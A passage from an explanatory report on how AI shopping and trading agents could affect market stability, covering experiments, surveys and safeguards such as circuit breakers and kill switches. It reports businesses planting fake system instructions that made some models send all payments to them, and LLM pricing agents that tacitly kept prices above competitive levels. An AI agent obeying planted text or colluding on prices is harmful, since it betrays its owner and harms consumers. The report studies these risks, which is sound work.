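A 10% discount wins a product one or two extra sales in a hundred, similar to how people respond to the price of a particular brand. That is far too little to start a cycle of mass switching. However, telling the agents to prioritise price made them considerably more sensitive to it, and many owners would give that instruction.

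Position on the page had a larger effect than price. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move allowed a 17% increase. GPT-4.1 favoured the far-left column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle one. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias. It also remained when agents received a plain ranked list with no page or pictures. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that agents in these tests picked from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Whoever orders the page therefore has a lot of influence over what agents buy.

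A routine software update produced a more worrying result for sellers. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted substantially between products that had not changed. Some stapler brands got no sales from any of the three models. People's tastes change gradually and at different times, but if one assistant places half of all agent orders, a new version could redirect demand for thousands of products overnight, and sellers would have no way to predict it.

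Sellers can also adapt their listings to the buyer. Allouah and his co-authors had a second model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, to appeal to the buying agent. This made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the rest the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for a phone cover. The researchers changed only one listing at a time, and if every seller rewrote its listings, many of these gains would probably cancel out.

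### Agents on both sides

The mock shop's products were only listings, but in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, every business has an agent too. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages them, receives offers and pays for one. The customer might want a plate of flautas at a place with live music. If the dish costs $11 on average, the researchers count getting both as worth $22 to the customer. An agent that gets both for $10 gains $12, but one that pays $10 at a restaurant without live music loses the whole $10.

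When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With ordinary keyword search they did worse, but still better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without knowing whether it has live music.

The agents shopped worse when they had more choice. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a handful of businesses no matter how many they could see.

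The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60–100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Choices were most evenly spread for GPT-4.1 in the market for building contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. Under those conditions, a business gains more from replying faster than from cutting its price or improving its food, which would likely lead to a race for speed like the one among high-frequency traders.

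This bias makes provider-hopping less likely, since an agent that stops at the first acceptable offer never notices that a rival has become a dollar cheaper. But it weakens the competition that keeps prices low. The model makers will presumably fix it, because owners want agents that compare offers, and the fix would make mass switching more likely.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by adding fake awards or reviews to their descriptions, or by planting fake system instructions telling customers' agents to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions. Planted text could cause the same correlated errors as the false market commentary that Ross and colleagues showed to their trading agents, because one description reaches every agent that searches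 for a restaurant.

Because the agents and businesses in this marketplace did not learn from one day to the next, the experiment can show how badly a market works on a given day, but not whether its prices would settle, drift or cycle.

### Strong agents against weak ones

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person, including snowboards and ping-pong balls.

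The company ran three other versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while in another version an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

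The people with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger agent. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change the prices it got.

The sellers were colleagues with things they wanted to get rid of, and a firm selling to strangers would press any advantage harder. The ratings still matter for how such a market behaves, because shoppers normally discipline bad sellers and bad tools by leaving them, and a shopper who thinks a poor deal was fair has no reason to leave.

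### Sellers that avoid price wars

When AI agents set sellers' prices, the bigger worry may be that prices are too steady. Fish and her co-authors put two language-model sellers into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for their pricing programs. Each unit costs $1 to make. A run lasts 300 periods. In each period, each model sees its own past sales and profits and both sellers' past prices, writes notes for its next turn, and sets a price. The models can't communicate and are instructed only to maximise long-run profit.

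Two competing sellers should charge $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge $1.92. The market's demand formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Profits |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 each |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 each |
| One cuts to $1.65, the other stays at $1.92 | $41 and $20 |

GPT-4 did not reason like a seller thinking only about the current period, who would always undercut $1.92. Its prices stayed above $1.47, and how far above depended on the wording of its instructions. When the instructions reminded it that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was about $1.69. When they instead told it to avoid anything that hurts profitability, prices were considerably higher, sometimes above the monopoly level.

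The models' notes suggested that the reason was a wish to avoid price wars, since 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. To test whether this worry affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced a model's notes with one such sentence, and had it choose prices again. It set substantially higher prices than before. In ordinary play, the models also answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over the following periods. In the terms of the Amazon example, each reaction was smaller than the last, so disturbances died out.

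A newer model, GPT-5.2, did much the same. In February 2026 the researchers ran it with the instructions that had led to the higher prices, and it charged $1.79 on average. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's and Google's models. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, a 2026 study by Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in a different market, where the competitive price was 6 and the cartel price 8. Prices again settled above the competitive level. When the agents could talk to each other, some began to raise concerns about collusion.

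Buyers' agents can hold back from competing in the same way. Fish and her co-authors also had two models bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Two competing bidders should each offer close to the full value. When their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the models often bid far less, and each kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

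All these markets had only two sellers or two bidders, and no newcomer could enter and undercut them. Mixing the two sets of instructions also reduced the effect. The seller reminded about lower prices earned more than its rival. The rival lowered its prices in response, but both still charged more than $1.47. Firms would have some incentive to move towards the more competitive instructions, but the experiments don't show how far they would move.

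Field evidence from German petrol stations supports the same conclusion. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied them after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing. Stations with no nearby competitor gained nothing from the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36%. Better demand prediction should have helped the stations without competitors too, so weaker competition is the more natural explanation.

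A 36% higher margin raises the price of petrol by much less than 36%. A station that earned 8 cents on a litre would earn about 11, and the driver would pay 3 cents more. The software was not a language model, and the researchers inferred its use instead of observing it. But the study covered real stations and customers, which none of the experiments did.

High, steady prices are bad for shoppers but fairly good for stability, because a seller that fears a price war is unlikely to make the small cut that starts a provider-hopping cycle. A market could still alternate between high prices and provider-hopping if sellers kept prices high for months until one undercut the others and every shopping agent moved to it the same afternoon.

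### Shelves, vans and no trading halts

Physical limits slow most feedback loops in markets for goods. A shop with 200 toasters can sell only 200, so a buying rush ends when they are gone. Delivery takes days, which gives people time to spot a mistake and cancel. Households also rarely buy everyday goods with borrowed money, so falling prices don't force them to sell the way they force investors to sell in the loss and margin spirals of financial markets.

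Markets for everyday goods also lack the protections of a stock exchange. No market maker is there to sell toasters when the shops run out, so the last agents to arrive get nothing instead of paying a bit more. Few traders buy underpriced goods to resell, because storage and postage use up the profit, so a wrong price can last. The two copies of the fly textbook stayed above a million dollars for at least ten days, whereas the E-mini recovered in about 20 minutes. No exchange watches the whole market and can pause it. A platform such as Amazon could do so for its own sellers, but a cycle among electricity retailers runs through separate companies, each of which sees only its own customers join and leave.

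The physical limits that slow switching are also weakest for insurance, the example Reid and colleagues use. Policies don't need to be stocked or delivered, and an agent can switch to a new one in seconds. They are also easy to compare on price, and the agents in the mock shop were most likely to make the same choices when prices were easy to compare.

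## Evidence from live financial markets

AI agents place very few orders in online shops, but programs have done much of the trading in financial markets for years. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, told a central bankers' conference that models drive a large part of trading in stocks, currencies and the most heavily traded government bonds. Most of these programs carry out or refine decisions people have made, within limits people have set. Agents that choose for themselves what to buy and sell do far less of the trading, though it is hard to say exactly how much.

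### How much AI agents trade

The Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body of firms active in wholesale markets, interviewed practitioners for *AI in Trading* (2026). The practitioners most often described AI as a small part of a larger trading system, such as a model that forecasts prices or measures liquidity. Humans supervised all of the systems, and the board knew of no generative AI that traded directly.

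One of its illustrative cases is a dealer who quotes currency prices to clients. A language model turns news and central bank statements into a score. Other models use the score, among many inputs, to predict prices, and a reinforcement-learning program adjusts the dealer's quotes and the timing of its trades. Before any order leaves the firm, separate software without AI checks the order's price and size and the firm's total position. The language model only scores text because it is too slow to do more.

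The board's members are the firms whose controls it describes, so they have an interest in presenting a reassuring picture. However, the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, reached a similar conclusion in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). It wrote that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading but that fully autonomous trading by agents is not. Breeden also said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she was citing the board's review, so her statement is not independent evidence. She added that the way firms use autonomous AI could change quickly.

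*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 23% of finance firms had adopted agentic AI beyond the pilot stage and another 29% were running pilots. The combined figure of 52% seems to contradict the evidence above, but the 352 firms surveyed include lenders, insurers and payment companies, and four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office. About 40% used AI of any kind for trading and portfolio work, again counting pilots.

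The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, asked more precise questions in a survey they published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the answers of the 105 firms that completed it:

| What the firms said about AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed them | 80% |
| Use them to support people's decisions | 80% |
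| Have some that carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Have some that need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have some that start and carry out actions with little supervision | 2% |
| Use them for sensitive acts such as executing trades, or plan to within a year | at most 9% |

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while, though they have a stake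 in that forecast.

These surveys leave out ordinary investors, who have gone further than the professionals in handing trading to AI agents. Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts can place orders that no trading desk reviews. Together they probably trade much less than large funds do, but Robinhood has not published a figure that would confirm this.

Human approval also doesn't ensure that traders act differently from one another. If analysts at twenty firms ask the same model about the same announcement, and each firm's trader approves the resulting order, the orders can be as alike as if the model had sent them. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of finance firms used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms consider most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of the firms said they deeply understood the outside systems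 they use.

### Crypto and prediction markets

An AI agent that trades shares needs a broker, and the broker can refuse an order. On a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records cryptocurrency trades, anyone who holds an account's private key can trade from it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works on agents that use blockchains. Some agents only read data or propose trades for a person to sign, while others hold the key and sign trades themselves. Nobody can reverse a completed trade, so any loss from a mistaken order is permanent.

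Other traders can also see many orders before they go through. On many blockchain exchanges, a formula sets the price so that the number of tokens in a pool times the number of dollars in it stays constant. Ignoring fees, an agent that spends $5,000 in a pool of 1,000 tokens and $100,000 should receive 47.6 tokens. If another program sees the order and spends $5,000 first, the agent gets only 43.3 tokens, and the program then sells its own 47.6 tokens for $5,475. The agent could prevent this by refusing to pay much more than the current price, but it has to know to do so.

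Prediction markets sell "yes" contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and "no" contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" costs 55 cents and "no" costs 42, a program that buys both pays 97 cents for a certain dollar. Finding such trades takes only simple arithmetic, and making them creates a correcting feedback loop, because the buying pushes the two prices back towards a total of $1. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated that traders made about $40 million from such trades on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, in the year to April 2025.

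The ledger records each of these trades, but not whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent signed it. Any figure for AI agents' share of crypto or prediction-market trading is therefore an estimate based on patterns of behaviour, such as trading around the clock.

### Contests between models

In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in a public contest, Alpha Arena. For about two and a half weeks, the models traded contracts that follow the prices of six cryptocurrencies, using borrowed money. All six received the same kind of instructions and market data. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost roughly 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%.

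The ranking is weak evidence of skill. With ten times leverage, a 5% move in a coin changes the value of a position by half, so a few lucky or unlucky trades could account for the whole gap between first and last. The models' trading habits are more informative. Some often bet on falling prices, while Claude almost never did, so the same data led different models to take opposite sides. This is some evidence that models behave differently from each other on ordinary days, but the contest included no sudden false report of the kind that made Wang and Saxena's three models all sell.

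In a longer and larger test, *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage portfolios of American shares and Polymarket contracts at live prices for 50 days. The models that people rate highest in conversation did not earn the most. Owners who choose an agent by its general reputation may therefore end up using the same model without getting better trades.

Live tests avoid some common faults of tests on old prices. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, only 47 had stated trading costs, and only 50 had a clear separation in time between the data used to build them and the data used to test them. A system tested without costs can look profitable even if its fees would have exceeded its gains. But contests like Alpha Arena show only how models trade, not how their trading affects a market, because $60,000 spread over six accounts can't move the price of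 bitcoin.

### What earlier automation did to markets

High-speed trading offers the closest historical comparison, because it went from rare to dominant within about a decade and is well documented. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its published quotes automatically, which made trading by computer programs much easier, and it introduced the change for different shares at different times. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this staggered introduction to compare shares that had switched with shares that had not. After the switch, spreads narrowed for large companies' shares, and quotes reflected more of the available information. The effects were weak for smaller companies.

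*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examines how high-speed firms traded during the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price changes, using data in which Nasdaq had marked those firms' trades. When a single share jumped or plunged, the firms on balance traded against the move, selling as the price rose or buying as it fell. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that the firms had caused the moves.

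A likely reason is that a firm has one limit on its total risk. A firm willing to hold $20 million of shares can easily absorb $1 million of selling in one company, but not in each of fifty companies at once. This fits the account of 2010, when high-speed firms reached their usual limits and began to sell.

A trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so a one-in-a-thousand move happens about twice a day in each share. These shocks are small compared with a crash. The finding is reassuring about routine turbulence, but the exception for simultaneous moves is more relevant to market-wide stability.

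In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that finished within a second and a half, with at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day. Such moves were much more common at durations too short for a person to react, which the researchers took as a sign that programs were trading only with each other.

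The price data did not identify the traders, so this last step is an inference. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined similar events and attributed most of them to a type of order that sweeps through one exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, some of the spikes came from trading rules and the splitting of trading across exchanges, and a single large order could set one off.

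Language-model traders are mostly too slow to take part in events this brief, since a model needs seconds to read and answer. The pattern Brogaard and colleagues found is more relevant to them. Agents could well steady individual shares while making market-wide falls worse. A study that averaged over all price moves would miss the second effect.

### Whether funds that use AI trade alike

Researchers have looked for herding in the records that investment funds must publish. In *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (NBER, 2026), Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu sorted 7,896 American hedge funds by whether their strategy descriptions mention AI methods for generating trades. The AI funds made up 2.7% of the sample in 2023 and held about $12 billion in 2024. Their returns were less alike than those of other funds, with an average correlation between pairs of funds of 0.021,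 compared with 0.124.

An earlier version of the same study, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more. The newer analysis excludes the part of returns that funds share with a benchmark, which may explain some of the change. Because the finding reversed between versions, it is weak evidence for either side.

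Meng and Xupeng Chen (2026) studied a much broader group of funds in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*. The November 2026 version replaced an earlier theoretical paper and bases its results on public filings. They started with the brochures that 1,067 American investment advisers file with the SEC. They searched for terms such as "machine learning" and labelled the 702 brochures with no matches as not disclosing AI. An AI classifier read the relevant sentences in the other 365. After the researchers settled ten disputed cases, 163 advisers were classified as disclosing AI use in investment decisions, 868 as not disclosing it and 36 as unclear.

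They then linked the labels to monthly fund records from July 2019 to July 2026. For each pair of funds with different advisers, they calculated how closely the returns moved together over twelve months. They compared pairs in which both advisers disclosed AI use with pairs in which neither did, controlling for fund size and how many of the same shares the funds held.

The pairs that disclosed AI use moved together slightly less. If an ordinary pair has a correlation of 0.50, the estimate implies about 0.39 for a disclosing pair, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.53, so the data are consistent with no difference. The interval is wide because the 6.6 million observations come from only 34 disclosing advisers and 168 others.

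To compare selling under stress, the researchers measured how much of each fund's portfolio other funds in its group were selling heavily. Suppose a fund has 60% of its money in one share and 40% in another. If funds with 30% of the group's assets sold the first share heavily and funds with 10% sold the second heavily, the overlap is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. The table compares the two groups' averages in three turbulent periods.

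| Period | Extra overlap among disclosing funds, in percentage points | 95% interval | Smallest difference the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1.6 | −1.0 to 6.8 | 5.9 |
| August 2024 | 4.1 | −0.3 to 6.8 | 6.0 |
| April 2025 | 3.3 | −1.6 to 6.3 | 6.5 |

All three estimates point towards more selling together, but none is clearly different from zero. The last column matters most because this test would usually have missed a real difference of four percentage points, which might be enough to deepen a fall. The three periods also involve many of the same advisers, so the estimates aren't independent.

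Month-end holdings give only rough evidence on this question, because a fund that sold in a panic and bought back a week later could look as if it had never traded. The filings also omit the hedge funds and market makers whose reactions shape a crash, and cover mutual funds and similar products, whose managers trade slowly.

Meng and Chen also tested the popular view that large investors' portfolios are growing more alike. Among 1,556 managers, the similarity of their active bets (where each departs from a benchmark) rose by 228% between 2013 and 2025 when the benchmark was the managers' combined portfolio, but by only 28% when it was the average manager. Much of the increase came from the growth of the ten largest stocks, which made funds look more alike. A regulator who treated the larger figure as a sign of AI herding would mostly be measuring that growth.

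### Why disclosure is a poor measure of use

Advisers can use AI without mentioning it in their brochures. Only 15% of the advisers disclosed AI use in investment decisions, whereas about 40% of the finance firms in the Cambridge survey used AI for trading and portfolio work. The two groups differ, but the gap suggests that many advisers who use AI are counted as non-users. Other firms exaggerate their use of AI. The Dutch regulator warned of this "AI washing", and the SEC has taken action against misleading claims of this kind.

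Mislabelling advisers makes real differences between AI users and non-users look smaller. Suppose 80% of the disclosing advisers use AI to make decisions, and so do 40% of the rest. A simple comparison of the two groups would then show only 40% (80% − 40%) of the true difference between users and non-users. A true gap of ten percentage points in selling overlap would appear as four, which is too small for the study to detect reliably.

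The labels also come from current brochures, so an adviser that started using AI in 2025 counts as an AI user in March 2020, before modern language models were on the market. The brochures don't reliably identify the model either. Two advisers that disclose AI use may use entirely different systems, while the theory of correlated errors concerns agents that share one.

Even classifying the brochures consistently was difficult. Meng and Chen gave the 365 excerpts to a second AI model, Qwen3-235B, with the same rule. It dropped 71 of the advisers that the first classifier had labeled "yes" and added 47 others. With its labels, the disclosing funds clearly moved together less. Separately, using an alternative reading of the ten disputed advisers shrank the original estimate by more than two thirds. The results therefore neither establish nor rule out that shared models make markets fragile.

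### Records that could settle the question

Meng and Chen write that a direct test would need the date each firm deployed a model, the model's supplier and version, its data sources, the decisions that use its output, and any changes people made to those decisions. Most of this information already exists, but in separate places.

| Who holds records | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
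| Trading firms | Models, versions, dates and overrides | Other firms' records |
| Model suppliers | Which customers use which version, and when it changes | Most customers' orders |
| Brokers with agent accounts | Each agent's orders and often its model | Trading elsewhere |
| Exchanges and regulators | Orders across many firms | The model behind each order |

Regulators are best placed to link these records because they can require firms to hand them over. Since 2018, European rules have made firms report a code for any algorithm responsible for an investment decision. Regulators can't tell from the code whether two firms' algorithms run on the same language model, but they could if firms also reported the model's supplier and version.

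Without such a field, it is hard to learn from past events. In April 2025 a false post about a pause in American tariffs swung the S&P 500 from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% within minutes, according to AFM. Public prices show how large the error was, but not how much of the buying came from AI systems that had read the post, or how many of those systems shared a model.

Model updates would be a particularly useful test. When a supplier replaces one version with another, every agent on that model changes on the same day, while agents on other models do not. A broker such as Robinhood could compare the two groups' trading before and after the update, much as Hendershott and his co-authors compared shares that had and had not switched to automatic quotes. The broker could also estimate *ρ* from real orders by measuring how closely agents on one model trade alike after the same headline.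 Estimating the feedback multiplier *k* is harder because it requires order data from many brokers during a sharp fall.

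## Safeguards and how they perform in tests

Nobody has measured how alike AI agents' trades are in live markets, or how strongly a fall in prices would trigger further falls, so safeguards have to work without those numbers. Regulators wrote most existing safeguards for people and fixed-rule programs. Exchanges can halt trading, and firms can block or cancel their own orders. The Bank of England has raised the idea of a switch that would stop AI trading across a market, and researchers have begun to test ways of making agents act less alike.

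### Trading halts

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit. The United States has one for the whole share market, which depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt, but only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, but only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | No more trading that day |

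A separate rule covers individual stocks. For most of the day, a large company's stock can trade only within 5% of its average price over the last five minutes, and the band is wider for most smaller companies. If the average is $100, nobody can sell below $95. If the lowest offer stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

The band follows the price, so it works better against sudden drops than slow ones. In a steady fall, the five-minute average roughly equals the price two and a half minutes earlier. A share that loses 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its average and never triggers a pause, although it loses about 10% in ten minutes. A steady fall has to reach about 2% a minute to trigger a pause.

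In 1991, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein set out an argument for trading halts. In a crash, buyers can't tell what price their orders will get, so even those who think the market is cheap hold back. A halt lets them see how much is for sale and gives them time to arrive. The five-second pause in 2010 fits this account, since buyers came back when trading reopened.

Market-wide halts had a bigger test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four separate days. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and the index never went on to fall 13%. A working group of American exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market. This is fairly weak evidence, because the index still closed 9.5% down on March 12 and 12% down on March 16, nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts, and the exchanges were judging a rule they run themselves.

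Halts can also speed up a fall as the limit gets near, because anyone who has to sell that day would rather do it before trading stops. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models this "magnet effect". Optimistic investors in the model borrow to buy shares, and they sell as a halt approaches because they can't adjust their holdings during it. Pessimists then have more influence on the price, which falls further and becomes more volatile, and the halt becomes more likely.

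China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On January 4 the index fell 5% in the early afternoon and was down 7% within minutes of reopening. On January 7 it fell 5% in under 15 minutes and was down 7% about two minutes after the halt ended. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

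The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so once trading resumed after the first halt, a small further fall would lock sellers in until the next day. The first two American thresholds are six points apart. But the breaker doesn't explain why prices were falling. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On January 11, with no breaker in force, the index fell about 5% again. The magnet effect explains the speed of the selling after each reopening better than it explains the fall itself.

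Pausing some securities while others trade can push a fund's price away from the value of its holdings. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 securities, most of them funds that hold shares. A trader who buys a fund for less than its shares are worth normally sells those shares to lock in the profit. The many pauses made this hard, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

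When AI agents are trading, the benefit of a halt depends on whether anyone uses the time to check information. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a person, or an agent with a second source, to find out that a report is false. An agent that only rereads the same report will probably place the same order when trading resumes. Agents can also calculate exactly how far prices are from triggering a halt, so a market full of them could have a stronger magnet effect, although nobody has tested this.

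### Limits and kill functions inside firms

Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, American brokers must automatically check every order before it reaches an exchange, including orders from customers who connect to the exchange directly. The broker's software must reject any order that would take the customer over a preset credit limit, appears to have the wrong price or size, or appears to be a duplicate.

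European rules in force since 2018 add a limit on how many times a program can repeat the same strategy before a person has to switch it back on. They also require a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. The firm must know which program, trader or client each order came from.

A typing error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows both the value and the weakness of such checks. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's fixed limits blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in pieces, and $1.4 billion was sold on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader had clicked past a pop-up list of 711 warnings that showed only the first 18 lines. Knight Capital's limit on the account involved in its 2012 losses also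 failed to stop orders, because it was not connected to anything that could block them.

The kill function cancels only orders that are still waiting to be filled. An agent that is panic selling usually sells at whatever price is available, so there may be nothing left to cancel by the time somebody uses it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the rule that sharply reduced the fall froze new orders automatically. Cancelling orders also leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, without the sell orders it was relying on to get rid of it.

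Hall argued that trading algorithms need both internal stop limits and outside human oversight, including a kill switch. A stop limit that halts a program's trading removes a seller from a falling market, but one that makes the program sell everything it holds is a stop-loss order, which can cause chain reactions.

Even limits that work perfectly apply to only one firm at a time. If a hundred firms each have a $10 million limit and each sells $9 million of the same shares, the market has to absorb $900 million of sales even though every firm stayed within its limit. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in November that agents could strain markets even if each one worked as its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

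### A kill switch for the whole market

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for simulations to explore, not as a plan. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

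The operator of a switch meant to stop only AI trading would have to know which orders come from AI agents. Exchanges can see which account placed an order, but not whether an AI model was behind it. An agent trading from a home computer through an ordinary brokerage account could look like a person. Business Quarter reports that firms themselves still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

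The operator would also have to tell a fault from a sensible reaction to bad news. Suppose faulty agents cause one in 200 sharp falls, and a detector catches 90% of those but also goes off in 1% of the others. Out of 20,000 sharp falls, it would go off in 90 of the 100 caused by faulty agents and in 199 of the other 19,900, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. There are hardly any real cases from which to build a more accurate detector.

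The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' view that agents might act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers as firms now use them. The members come from finance, technology and universities, and their views are not Bank policy. Some worried that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system along with the faulty program. The consortium's minutes for June (2026) record the view that mistakes spreading gradually across firms may only show up when somebody compares the firms.

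Switching off AI agents can make a crash worse, because it removes buyers as well as sellers. In the earlier example, automatic rules sell 250 shares for each dollar the price falls and bargain hunters buy 200, which gives a *k* of 0.1 and turns a $1 shock into a fall of $1.11. Suppose AI agents do 100 of the selling and 150 of the buying. Without them, net sales double from 50 to 100 shares per dollar. If market makers' programs stop too, and the thinner order book doubles price impact, *k* rises to 0.4 and the fall to $1.67.

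If the agents made 200 of the sales and none of the purchases, the same switch would steady the market. The operator would need to know which case applied, and probably wouldn't. Hall said in November that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The more liquidity agents normally supply, the more a switch would remove.

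A narrower restriction avoids some of this. After a share falls 10% in a day, an American rule lets short sellers (people selling borrowed shares) sell only above the highest bid, while everyone else trades normally. Regulators could similarly limit how much AI agents sell in a falling market but let them keep buying.

### A simulated market of AI wealth advisers

An alternative to stopping agents is to have them use different models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) lists variety among models and pre-trade caps on orders as defences against synchronised selling. Ross and colleagues doubt that more providers would help much, because capable models made similar errors. They call for audits that measure correlation across all the models in use.

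*Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, by the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli, compares several kinds of variety in one simulation. It models automated wealth management, in which an AI agent advises each client, checks the risk and places the trades. The simulated market has 20 shares, with underlying returns drawn from blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. In the baseline, the agents manage 5% of the market.

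Agents' trades move prices in proportion to the square root of the buying or selling that the market has not yet absorbed. If a share typically moves 2% a day, unabsorbed selling equal to a quarter of a day's volume lowers its price by 1%, and a full day's volume lowers it by 2%. The market absorbs 5% of the remaining amount each day.

Each agent's view of a stock has three parts: one personal to the client, one from the company whose AI model the agent uses, and one common to all the models. Kohli set the companies' market shares from data on chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest company had 80.5%. For the overlap between models, he used Ross and colleagues' estimate of about one half. The views of two clients of the same company then have a correlation of 0.6, and those of clients of different companies about 0.29. On average, the clients' views together are about as varied as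 those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over a huge number of companies would raise that number only to 3.5.

Two automatic rules then override the views:

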